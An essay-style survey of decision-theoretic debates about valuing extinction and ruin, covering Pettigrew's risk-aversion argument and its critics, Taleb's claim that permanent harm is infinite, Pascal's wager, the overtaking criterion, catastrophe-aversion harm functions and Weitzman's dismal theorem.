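Extinction reduces the value flow to zero, but a world full of suffering could make it negative, so the integral can be negative too. Suppose humanity would have produced one system-year every year for a million years. The loss from extinction is 1,000,000 system-years, while the loss from a permanent tyranny that makes the value flow −0.5 is 1,500,000. Total destruction is therefore not the greatest possible harm, and the destroyed fraction f cannot represent the difference because it cannot exceed 1.

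Greaves mentions views on which preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and arguments that humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be good on balance. On such views, going from 99% of people dead to everyone dead could be an improvement. Handfield expects that the impartial reasons for continuing the species will at some point become reasons for ending it. If he is right, some later generation will have to choose between its own projects and the impartial good.

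### Can risk aversion favour extinction?

Risk aversion usually strengthens the case for preventing extinction. Kent used it to argue that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. In his comparison, everyone's death is the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, adds a worse outcome, and risk aversion then weakens the case for preventing extinction.

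Pettigrew uses a decision theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each successive improvement, multiplied by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. For example, a birdwatcher with an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none has an expected number of 50. But if she is moderately risk-averse, with k = 1.5, the gamble is worth only 100 × 0.5¹·⁵, or about 35.

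Pettigrew then imagines four futures for humanity. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column gives the weight of each future at k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling: long and mediocre, or shorter and happier | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
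| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with that probability shared among the other three futures in proportion to their existing chances. The donation's expected value is about a billion years of very happy life. Saving 100 young children would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

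With k = 1.5 the donation does harm. A long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, but it now has less than a quarter of the weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, and the extra risk of misery outweighs everything else. The best choice in the model is to give the money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

Pettigrew also argues that this may be the right choice even for people who like risk. Suppose a climber is leading a roped group and must decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would want to go on and three to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who may harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so anyone who decides for them should be cautious. He does not conclude that anyone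 should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that one of the assumptions is false, and he leaves open which conclusion to draw.

He finds that the result survives large changes in the probability of extinction, but at k = 1.5 other changes could reverse it. Art and knowledge could do so if they made the happy future several times as valuable. Both charities might also spend some of the money on making the future better if humanity survives, and preventing extinction then soon becomes the better choice again. Preventing extinction would also win, with no other changes, if the chance of a long miserable future were below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a chance closely enough to tell these figures apart.

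In the main reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. Many people share Pettigrew's intuition that the climber should turn back, but they think a duty not to expose others to serious risks without their consent would explain it more naturally. Such a duty would also fit the common view that a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how the patient feels about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not claim that the duty exists, only that these intuitions give little support to Pettigrew's rule.

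They add that future people's attitudes to risk depend on what we choose. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be fairly satisfied, and would grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, then by that child's cautious standards she should have waited. If she waits, then by the second child's bolder standards she should have taken the gamble. The rule cannot guide her, because whichever she chooses, it implies that she should have chosen the other.

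Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a similar fault. He argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good a gamble is for each person, given that person's own attitude, and then combining the results. This is impossible for someone who would exist under only some outcomes, since the gamble has no overall value for that person. Almost everyone in a distant future is in this position.

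These objections count against choosing cautiously on behalf of future people, but not against Pettigrew's argument about a donor who is personally risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last objection does apply to that argument. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes by opposing permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given cut in the chance of misery is better if it makes a happy or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Trying to hasten extinction might also make misery more likely. Not everyone will agree to stop having children, so the attempt would probably involve weapons or environmental ruin, and it could fail and leave survivors in a terrible world.

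Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a good reason not to hasten extinction, but their reply doesn't show that extinction is the worst outcome. A risk-averse donor who accepts both the reply and Pettigrew's figures should fund the prevention of lasting misery before the prevention of extinction.

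## What follows if permanent harm is counted as infinite?

If permanent harm is infinite, losing a thousandth of a system forever is as bad as losing all of it, and every possible action has infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues treat permanent harm as infinite to argue that nobody should risk ruin, but taken literally, this gives no reason to prefer a safe choice to a dangerous one. Comparing endless losses by their running totals solves most of these problems, but the smallest chance of a permanent loss still outweighs any temporary benefit.

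A steady yearly risk of ruin makes the expected future finite, so the problems arise only for a system that could have gone on forever. Suppose humanity is such a system.

### A small loss that lasts forever

A permanent loss of 0.1% adds up to one system-year every thousand years, while a permanent loss of everything adds up to one system-year every year. Both totals eventually pass any finite figure. If we record each loss only as infinite, the two count as equal.

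Soon after the 2014 paper appeared, the neurologist Novella (2014) asked in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* whether every permanent harm, however small, counts as infinite. He was willing to accept almost no risk of human extinction or the ruin of the Earth's ecosystem, but he saw no reason to treat all permanent harm that way.

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that spreads through a whole system and completely destroys the system or "an irreplaceable aspect" of it. A slight but permanent fall in the quality of the world's soil would probably not qualify.

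Neither limit follows from the infinity claim, which infers infinite harm from endless duration alone, regardless of how large the loss is or how far it spreads. Suppose a dam floods the only valley where a species of snail lives. The loss is complete, irreplaceable and permanent, so under the claim it is infinite. But it is also local, and Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. They pair local harm with recovery and systemic harm with irreversibility, so the snail's extinction, which is local but irreversible, fits neither category. The financial crash of 2008, their own example of a shock that spread through a connected system, doesn't fit either, because the world's economies later recovered.

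Counting only the loss of irreplaceable things as infinite harm doesn't narrow the category much. Every language, species and old painting is irreplaceable, and many building projects have some chance of destroying one, so they would carry some chance of infinite harm. We could count only the important ones, but then importance rather than duration would separate ruin from other losses.

The limits make more sense as practical advice about when to stop calculating. Taleb and colleagues say that precaution is decisive only for ruin and that people can balance it against other considerations in other cases. That policy is reasonable, but it treats ruin differently because so much is at stake. The infinity claim cannot justify this difference, since it gives the snail and the human species the same total.

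They have a better answer to the objection that people risk their lives whenever they cross a road. They reply that a human life is limited anyway, so a death in traffic is not the kind of ruin they mean. This fits the duration measure well, because the victim loses only the years they would have lived. By the same reasoning, the loss of the snail is finite if the species would have died out eventually, and the same is true of humanity.

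### Gains that last forever

The infinity claim also needs potential gains to be finite, which Taleb and colleagues say they necessarily are. But if a loss of 0.1% that lasts forever is infinite, so is an improvement of 0.1% that lasts forever. We then have to subtract one infinite total from another, and the subtraction has no fixed answer. Three projects show why:

- A project that adds 1% to the value flow forever and also removes 0.1% forever is ahead by 9 system-years after a thousand years and by 9,000 after a million. Its net gain grows without limit.
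- A project that adds 0.1% forever and removes 1% forever is behind by the same amounts, and its net loss grows without limit.
- A project that adds 1% forever, and from the fiftieth year also removes 1% forever, gains half a system-year in total and then stays level.

Each project has an infinite gain and an infinite loss, so "infinity minus infinity" would have to equal infinity, negative infinity and one half at the same time. Mathematicians therefore leave it undefined.

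We measure the harm of extinction against the future humanity would otherwise have had, so the harm is infinite only if that future would have lasted forever. In that case, an improvement could also have lasted forever. The permanence of extinction therefore doesn't justify counting its harm as infinite and every gain as finite, even though a gain ends if humanity dies out.

A stronger defence is that lasting gains are much rarer than lasting losses. Ord points out that someone else would usually have made a discovery a little later, so its benefit is temporary. It is also easier to break something forever than to improve it forever. Both points are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that gains must be finite. A biologist who saves the last breeding pair of a species prevents a permanent loss, so the benefit is as large as the loss would have been. The same is true of a spacecraft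 that deflects a large asteroid from the Earth.

Novella gives the example of physicists planning an experiment that could lead to cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole and destroying the Earth. He would run the experiment. Counting permanent harm as infinite rules the experiment out if the benefits of fusion are finite, and gives no answer if cheap power would make life better forever. Novella adds that fusion would reduce other dangers such as climate change, so the experiment might lower the total chance of ruin.

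### Pascal's wager in reverse

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should wager on God, because the reward is infinite if God exists and the cost is finite if not. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, write the expected value of the wager as

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

where p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having wagered if there is no God. The answer is the same for every p above zero. If we replace the infinite reward with an infinite harm, we get the argument that no finite gain can justify any risk of ruin.

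Hájek argues that Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises. A person could toss a coin and wager on God only if it lands heads. The expected value is then half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinity. Wagering only if one particular ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets also has infinite expected value. Hájek argues that the same may be true of anything a person does, because there is always some chance they will end up wagering on God. The calculation therefore gives nobody a reason to wager outright.

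The objection undermines the infinity claim in the same way. Suppose a company plans to release an organism that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin. If ruin is infinitely bad, the release has infinite expected harm. So does tossing a coin to decide, and so does cancelling the project, since a later manager might revive it or a competitor might release something similar. If all the options are equally bad, there is no longer an argument against the release, and a policy with a 90% chance of ruin is no worse than one with a 10% chance.

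Hájek and Jackson describe a natural reply. Anyone choosing between a 90% and a 10% chance of an infinite reward should obviously take the 90% chance, so we should use a kind of infinity that gets smaller when multiplied by a probability. Hájek worries that Pascal could not accept this. Pascal believed that nothing can be added to the infinite reward of salvation, which is hard to maintain if multiplication can reduce that reward.

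Taleb and his colleagues' argument does not depend on theology, so they could accept the repair. But if multiplying an infinite harm by a probability of 0.1 makes it smaller, multiplying it by the fraction destroyed, say 0.001, should make it smaller too. Permanent harms would then differ in size, and people could weigh them against each other and against permanent gains, which is the cost-benefit analysis that the infinity claim was supposed to rule out.

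### When precaution might also cause ruin

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem for precaution in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. In the version he calls the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and its mere possibility is enough to require the remedy.

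Manson compares this principle to Pascal's wager and applies an old objection to both. There might be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid harm, so wagering on Pascal's God could be a disaster. In the same way, a precaution might lead to a catastrophe. Hájek and Jackson mention people who wanted to ban DNA research because it could produce bacteria that kill everyone. But such a ban might leave humanity without a vaccine against a natural disease that kills everyone. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, we must both ban the research and continue it.

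Taleb and colleagues would say that their principle requires more than mere possibility. They think scientists can find out whether a harm could spread worldwide by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without knowing exactly what the harm would be. This test does exclude many harms, such as a bridge collapse, which doesn't spread.

However, the test excludes fewer policies than they suggest. They illustrate how connected the world has become with the fighting in Ukraine, the spread of Ebola and other regional events of 2014 that worried governments everywhere. A ban on a productive crop could also have distant effects, through a bad harvest, high food prices and a war. They call the appeal to famine a "deceitful strategy", like urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They may be right that better farm policy would do more against hunger than new crops. But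 under the infinity claim, they can dismiss the risk of a ban leading to ruin only if its probability is zero.

Rupert Read, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in a later work, *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, that precaution applies only to dangers that people might really face, not to far-fetched threats such as the revenge of a giant pumpkin. He admits that no formula separates mad threats from credible ones, but thinks people can tell the difference by judgement. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a doubt needs grounds and that nobody can doubt everything at once.

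Read's reply works for the pumpkin. It helps much less with a particle experiment or a new crop, where experts disagree about whether the danger is credible. It also conflicts with the argument he and his co-authors made in 2014, that being unsure whether a probability is zero is enough to make the expected harm infinite. By that argument, any chance that someone has wrongly dismissed a threat as mad makes its expected harm infinite again. If Read lets people use their judgement to ignore small possibilities, he has to give up the claim that every possibility of ruin is decisive.

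### Why infinity is hard to avoid

These results count against the infinity claim, but *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that rejecting it also has unwelcome consequences. In the paper's main example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal. But after 50,000 exchanges, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so she will almost certainly die at once.

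Only three responses are possible, and each has an unpleasant result. **Recklessness** accepts the whole series, which means that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any modest gain that is certain. **Timidity** rejects at least one exchange, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The third response accepts that every exchange is an improvement but denies that a series of improvements must end in something better than its starting point.

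The same choice arises for harms. A reckless person thinks that any disaster that is sure to happen is less bad than a tiny chance of one that lasts long enough. A timid person thinks that once a disaster is bad enough, it would be acceptable to make it a billion times worse in exchange for a 0.1% cut in its probability.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to what they call infinity obsession. To apply their argument to harm, suppose that a tiny chance of a long enough disaster is worse than the certainty of some shorter disaster. An endless disaster is worse than the long one, so the same tiny chance of an endless disaster is also worse than the certainty of the shorter one. This is the best support for the infinity claim because it doesn't require multiplying a probability by infinity, so rejecting that strange arithmetic is not enough to avoid the conclusion.

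Infinity obsession is still hard to accept. A reckless person who fears a finite disaster will stop worrying once the evidence makes the disaster improbable enough, but an infinity-obsessed person who fears an infinite one will stop only if its probability is exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant generation that can either build an excellent but finite utopia or keep looking for a way to produce infinite value, though such a way almost certainly doesn't exist. If that generation is infinity-obsessed, it will probably spend nearly all its resources on the search, perhaps forever. A society with the same attitude to harm would spend nearly all its resources on making ruin slightly less likely.

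People who are unsure whether permanent harm should count as infinite may also end up with reckless preferences. Some philosophers think we should handle doubts about morality like doubts about facts, by weighting each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who does this, and gives any weight to a reckless theory, will normally have reckless preferences. They treat this as a possible reason to handle moral doubt in some other way.

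They also discuss why infinity obsession might rarely change what people do. Buying cake and buying ice cream could each lead to an infinite payoff by some unknown route, but if the two chances are equal, they cancel. Policies that help humanity survive and flourish would also probably be best for both finite and infinite reasons. But the cancelling works only if the chances are exactly equal. A difference of even a trillionth of a trillionth would decide the choice, whatever the finite stakes.

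### Can a long record make a risk zero?

Taleb and colleagues recognize that a principle against every conceivable risk would be useless. They argue that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. People therefore don't need to worry that scratching their noses will set off a chain of events that ends all life.

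We can work out how much a clean record shows. The chance of surviving n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about e⁻ᵖⁿ when the risk p per trial is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a disaster, we can therefore be fairly confident that the risk per trial is below

3/n

but we cannot rule out any smaller risk.

Suppose there have been a trillion natural variations a day for 3 billion years. None of those roughly 10²⁴ trials caused ruin, so the risk from one more, such as scratching one's nose, is probably below 3 in 10²⁴. If a million system-years are at stake, the expected harm is at most about a ten-billionth of a second of everything humanity produces, which nobody needs to worry about. But if ruin is an infinite harm, even this tiny risk gives an infinite expected harm, and the long record without ruin is no longer reassuring.

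Shorter records show much less. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so their survival limits the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes to about 1 in 100,000, or 0.1% per century. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale for about 30 years. If each year is one trial, their record alone cannot rule out a yearly risk of nearly 10%. Taleb and colleagues make the same point when they say that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. (Biologists also have evidence about how the crops work, which this calculation ignores.)

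The Earth's record also has weaknesses. It includes mass extinctions, which Taleb and colleagues acknowledge and attribute partly to meteorites and volcanoes. They also say that we would not be here if nature had been more dangerous. That is true, but it weakens the evidence, because people can study their planet's history only if life there survived long enough to produce them, however dangerous the planet was.

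They could reply that a probability of practically zero is close enough to zero that people should ignore the risk. Elsewhere they describe an increase in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as not very worrying. Most people would agree, but if permanent harm is infinite, no probability above zero is too small to matter. Ignoring such risks also conflicts with the paper's argument that small risks add up when people keep taking them.

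A probability of exactly zero would solve the problem, because zero times infinity counts as zero in these calculations, as Hájek and Jackson note. But giving a possible event zero probability normally means being certain that it won't happen, and no finite record can justify that certainty.

### Is it safer to do nothing?

Taleb and colleagues offer another solution, which is to remove dangers instead of adding protections. They argue that people should stop an activity that threatens ruin or put up barriers that keep the damage local. They think a new intervention to prevent harm is "almost guaranteed" to have unforeseen effects, which may include new risks of ruin. When people have created an uncertain danger themselves, it is often best to stop the activity that causes it.

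But some dangers were not created by people, and doing nothing leaves those in place. A large asteroid may eventually hit the Earth if nobody builds a spacecraft that can deflect it. Thorstad points out that someone could also use such a spacecraft to push an asteroid towards the Earth. The sensible choice is the option with the lower risk, but under the infinity claim both options have infinite expected harm, so comparing their expected harms gives no reason to prefer either.

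Turner and Hartzell note that even abstaining from an activity has a downside, and Novella makes the same point about food. Feeding 7 billion people without genetically modified crops means relying more on other methods, which may need more land or pesticide and could be more dangerous.

Read accepts that the precautionary principle applies to inaction as well as action. He would refuse to choose between two dangerous options and look for a safer one instead. For example, people need not choose between modified crops and heavy use of pesticides if they can develop organic farming or combine crops with trees. He also recommends introducing new technology slowly. Refrigerator makers used chemicals called CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, but people found out in time to act. Read says that if the makers had used bromine instead, the damage could have ended civilisation before anyone could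 stop it.

This is good advice, and the refrigerator example shows why a slow start can be worth its drawbacks. But a safer option only makes ruin less likely. Organic farming also carries some risk, since lower yields could cause shortages. Read's advice therefore makes sense only if a smaller chance of ruin is better than a larger one, but under the infinity claim in its simple form, both are equally bad.

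### Comparing running totals

Economists who study growth without an end date have a method that can tell them apart, called the overtaking criterion. Instead of comparing two infinite totals, it compares the totals up to some date, and then up to later and later dates. If a(t) and b(t) are the value flows under options A and B, the lead of A over B after T years is

D(T) = ∫ [a(t) − b(t)] dt, from 0 to T

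Option A is better if D(T) eventually stays above zero by at least some fixed amount. When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected values for a(t) and b(t).

For a permanent loss, the expected running total is the probability times the destroyed fraction times T. A 0.1% loss adds up to 0.001 × T and a complete loss to T, so the complete loss is always a thousand times as large. Similarly, a 90% chance of ruin is nine times as bad as a 10% chance. The table compares the simple infinity claim with the overtaking criterion in five choices. For the fusion experiment, it assumes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin and a 50% chance of success, which would raise the value flow by 1%.

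| Choice | If permanent harm is simply infinite | By the overtaking criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 0.1% forever, or lose everything forever | Equally bad | Losing 0.1% is better |
| A 10% chance of ruin, or a 90% chance | Equally bad | The 10% chance is better |
| Lose 0.1% forever for certain, or take a one-in-a-million chance of ruin | Equally bad | The chance of ruin is better |
| Run the fusion experiment, or not, if the benefit lasts forever | No answer | Run it |
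| Run the fusion experiment, or not, if the benefit lasts 100 years | Do not run it | Do not run it |

The criterion answers Novella's question, since a small permanent harm is now a small fraction of a large one. It also gives weight to permanent gains and ranks safer options above dangerous ones. Hájek and Jackson describe similar repairs for Pascal's wager that compare options by their differences instead of their totals. The criterion cannot rank everything, because two futures may keep overtaking each other forever, but it can rank most of the choices that precaution is about.

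In the third row, a small chance of ruin is better than a certain but minor permanent loss, because 0.000001 × T is always less than 0.001 × T. Taleb and his colleagues may not like this result, because it means "avoid at all costs" is no longer the right advice when avoiding ruin would cause such a loss.

The last row shows a problem that the criterion leaves unsolved. If the benefit of fusion lasts 100 years, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.01 × 100, or half a system-year. The expected loss from the black hole is T divided by a trillion, which exceeds half a system-year only when T is more than 500 billion years. The experiment is therefore wrong only because of losses more than 500 billion years from now, while the Earth may become uninhabitable in about 500 million. If humanity would have ended by then anyway, the expected loss would be less than five hours of everything it produces, and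 the experiment would be well worth running.

A larger benefit only delays the point at which the extra risk outweighs it. Suppose one energy policy has a 1% chance of ruin, and another has a 1.000001% chance but doubles the value of everyone's life for a million years. The second policy's extra risk outweighs its benefit after 100 trillion years, about when the last stars should burn out, so the criterion rejects that policy. Beckstead and Thomas also describe this stronger form of infinity obsession, in which any difference in the chance of an infinite outcome outweighs every finite consideration.

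The criterion gives permanent effects lexical priority over temporary ones, so temporary benefits can decide a choice only when the permanent effects are exactly equal. Real policies almost never have exactly the same chance of causing a permanent loss. A government that followed the criterion and believed the future could be endless would therefore almost never have a reason to consider how its policies affect hunger, illness or poverty, unless those effects might last forever.

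## Can a steeply rising harm function set ruin apart?

A harm function that rises faster than the damage cannot by itself explain why ruin differs from other losses. If the function is finite at total destruction, ruin is only the largest of many large harms. If it has no limit, whether it sets ruin apart depends on where we cap the loss and what we count as one system.

If harm diverges near total destruction, as Taleb and colleagues claim, nearly all of it lies close to that point. Slow or failed recovery can make harm rise this steeply. Harm might also rise this way because deaths count for more when many happen together, even if the survivors recover equally well. To test this second explanation, we leave recovery aside and ask only how to value the deaths.

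### Deaths to a power

The simplest rule takes the number of deaths d in one event and raises it to a power:

harm = d^α

If α = 1, every death counts the same. If α = 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 100² = 10,000, while 100 accidents that each kill one person count as 100 in total. If α is below 1, deaths count for less when they happen together.

Regulators in several European countries use a related rule. They draw a line on a graph to show the highest frequency they will tolerate for accidents with at least a given number of deaths. Suppose they tolerate an accident with 10 or more deaths once a century. They would then tolerate one with 100 or more deaths once in 1,000 years if the exponent is 1, and once in 10,000 years if it is 2. Rheinberger and Treich object in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016) that such limits have little basis in theory.

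A power function makes the death of everyone enormously bad, but it doesn't set it apart from the death of almost everyone. With 8 billion people and α = 2, the last death adds about 16 billion units of harm, and the death before it adds only two units less. The function also doesn't reproduce Parfit's ranking. A war that kills 99% of people does 0.99², or 98%, of the harm of extinction, so the step from peace to war is 49 times as large as the step from war to extinction. To reverse this, α would have to be above about 69. The function would then be unusable for planning road safety, because an accident that killed two people would count as about 590 quintillion times as bad as an accident that killed one.

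Power functions also make the value of saving one person depend on people whom the rescue does not affect. Suppose a rescuer can save either one miner from a collapse that will kill 99 others or one miner who is trapped alone. At α = 2, the first rescue reduces harm by 199 units, from 10,000 to 9,801, and the second reduces it by 1 unit, although each saves one life and the 99 others die either way. Economists call such rules non-separable, and Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars see this as a problem.

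Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, object to power functions whatever the value of α. They argue that people treat an accident partly as a sign of future trouble, so its effect on society depends on more than the number of deaths. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, so every power function gives it a harm of zero, but it led to stricter regulation and turned many Americans against nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues would rather model the events likely to follow an accident.

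Their criticism weakens the case for a steep curve near total destruction. People can take a railway crash as a warning of the next one, but after extinction nobody would be left to warn. Extinction would still deprive humanity of all its future years, but duration-weighted harm already counts that loss.

### Are people averse to catastrophe?

A rule with these defects might still describe what people care about. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference.

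Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the US president and vice president, who do not fly together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths between the two is 0.02 whether or not they share a plane. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance of losing both. Flying separately cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000 but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one.

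Suppose a family of four must fly and one of four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, exactly one of them dies and the other three mourn. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. The expected number of deaths is one either way. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the family should fly together and that society should let them. At α = 2, however, harm is the square of the number of deaths, so the expected harm is ¼ × 4² = 4 if they fly together and 1 if they split up, and the family should split up.

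The president and vice president have good reason to fly separately, because if one dies, the other can take over. This reason is about being able to recover, and it would hold even if two deaths were exactly twice as bad as one.

Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to acceptance, 3 to aversion and 3 are mixed. In London, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's study of road accidents gave an exponent of 0.84, at which 100 deaths in one accident count as much as 48 deaths in separate ones.

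Two of the results pointing to aversion come from a study of nuclear accidents and a survey of 22 senior French officials. Nuclear accidents are more frightening than road accidents and harder for people to control. The officials were responsible for local safety, so they may have had other reasons to fear a large accident.

The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When it mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When Druckman later mentioned both, 43% chose the certain result. No fixed harm function can explain these answers, because the possible death tolls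 were the same under each wording.

The surveys are weak evidence that α ought to be below 1. People may prefer to prevent small accidents because they cannot feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000, not because of a moral judgement. The choices were also hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people.

A more serious limitation is that hardly any of these studies involve ruin. An accident on the London Underground, for example, doesn't threaten London's survival. The closest case is Cass Sunstein's comparison of a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200 people. He thinks the danger to 200 million should come first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That is plausible, but a country that lost two-thirds of its people might never recover, so the example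 doesn't show that the deaths themselves are disproportionately bad.

In their experiments, Schubert and colleagues did ask people about extinction. Reminding people of the long-term consequences changed their answers even though the number of deaths stayed the same, so a power function of the number of deaths cannot explain the change.

### Fairness against large accidents

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that aversion to large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a government must either let one of two people die and keep the other safe, or expose each to an independent 50% risk of death. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it replaces one certain death with a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. At α = 2, the expected harm rises from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5.

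The conflict does not depend on squaring. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two people's risks, and let h(1) and h(2) be the harm of one death and of two. Both people die with probability p₁p₂, and exactly one dies with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. The expected harm is therefore

(p₁ + p₂) × h(1) + p₁p₂ × [h(2) − 2h(1)]

Making the risks more equal, while keeping their sum the same, raises the product p₁p₂, from 0 to 0.25 in the example. This reduces the expected harm only if the bracket is negative, meaning that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Catastrophe aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad, so no harm function based on the number of deaths can satisfy both aims.

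Keller and Sarin put a choice of this kind to 53 people. A disease threatens 100 islanders, and there is not enough serum to protect them fully. If everyone gets the same dose, each has a 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all the serum, each northerner has a 5% chance of dying and each of the 50 southerners has a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. All but one person chose equal doses. At α = 2, the expected harm is 109 for equal doses and 108.75 for giving everything to the northerners, so the squared rule narrowly favours the plan that almost everyone rejected.

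People do not always put fairness first. In a 1982 study by Hammerton and colleagues, 100 of 118 participants would rather sacrifice one unidentified person than expose 100 people to a 1% risk each. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk.

Keeney's result also assumes that one person's death does not affect the other's chance of dying. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983) compares four arrangements for two people, each with one expected death. The last column gives the expected harm at α = 2.

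| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Chance that both die | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides whether both die or both live | 50% and 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Each faces an independent risk | 50% and 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 50% and 50% | 0% | 1 |
| One person is chosen in advance | 100% and 0% | 0% | 1 |

Tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies gives both the same chance and ensures that they don't both die. Fairness and catastrophe aversion are therefore compatible if people can draw lots. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's assumption of independent risks makes his result less relevant to real catastrophes. A flood or an epidemic usually threatens many people at once.

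Exactly one person dies in each of the last two rows of the table, so any rule based only on the number of deaths ranks them equally, although most people would find the coin toss fairer. The philosopher John Broome raised this objection to Keeney's definition of fairness, and Sarin therefore measures equality of risk separately from equality of outcome.

Equality of outcome gives no support to the divergence claim. Sarin suggests a measure that, for y deaths among N people, depends on

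((2y − N)/N)²

This measure is highest when everyone lives or everyone dies. In a group of 100 people, it is 0.96 after 99 deaths and 1 after 100, so the last survivor's death makes the outcome more equal. Sarin combines the measure with the number of deaths, so he need not call the last death an improvement. But anyone who values equal outcomes has a reason to give that death slightly less weight, rather than infinitely more.

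### Harm without a limit

A power function gives a finite harm for any finite number of deaths. The claim that harm diverges needs a function with no limit, and economists have studied one for climate change. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argues that we know too little to put narrow enough bounds on the possible damage. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the expected loss is infinite, even though extreme outcomes are unlikely.

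The theorem combines a steep utility function with a fat tail. A utility function converts consumption into well-being. If c is consumption as a share of its normal level, the function is

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where η measures aversion to risk. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman obtained the fat tail from the need to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide from limited evidence.

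Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified version to show how the two parts work together. In it, the chance that a disaster leaves consumption below a share x of normal is x². A disaster therefore has a 1% chance of leaving consumption below a tenth of normal, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving it below a hundredth.

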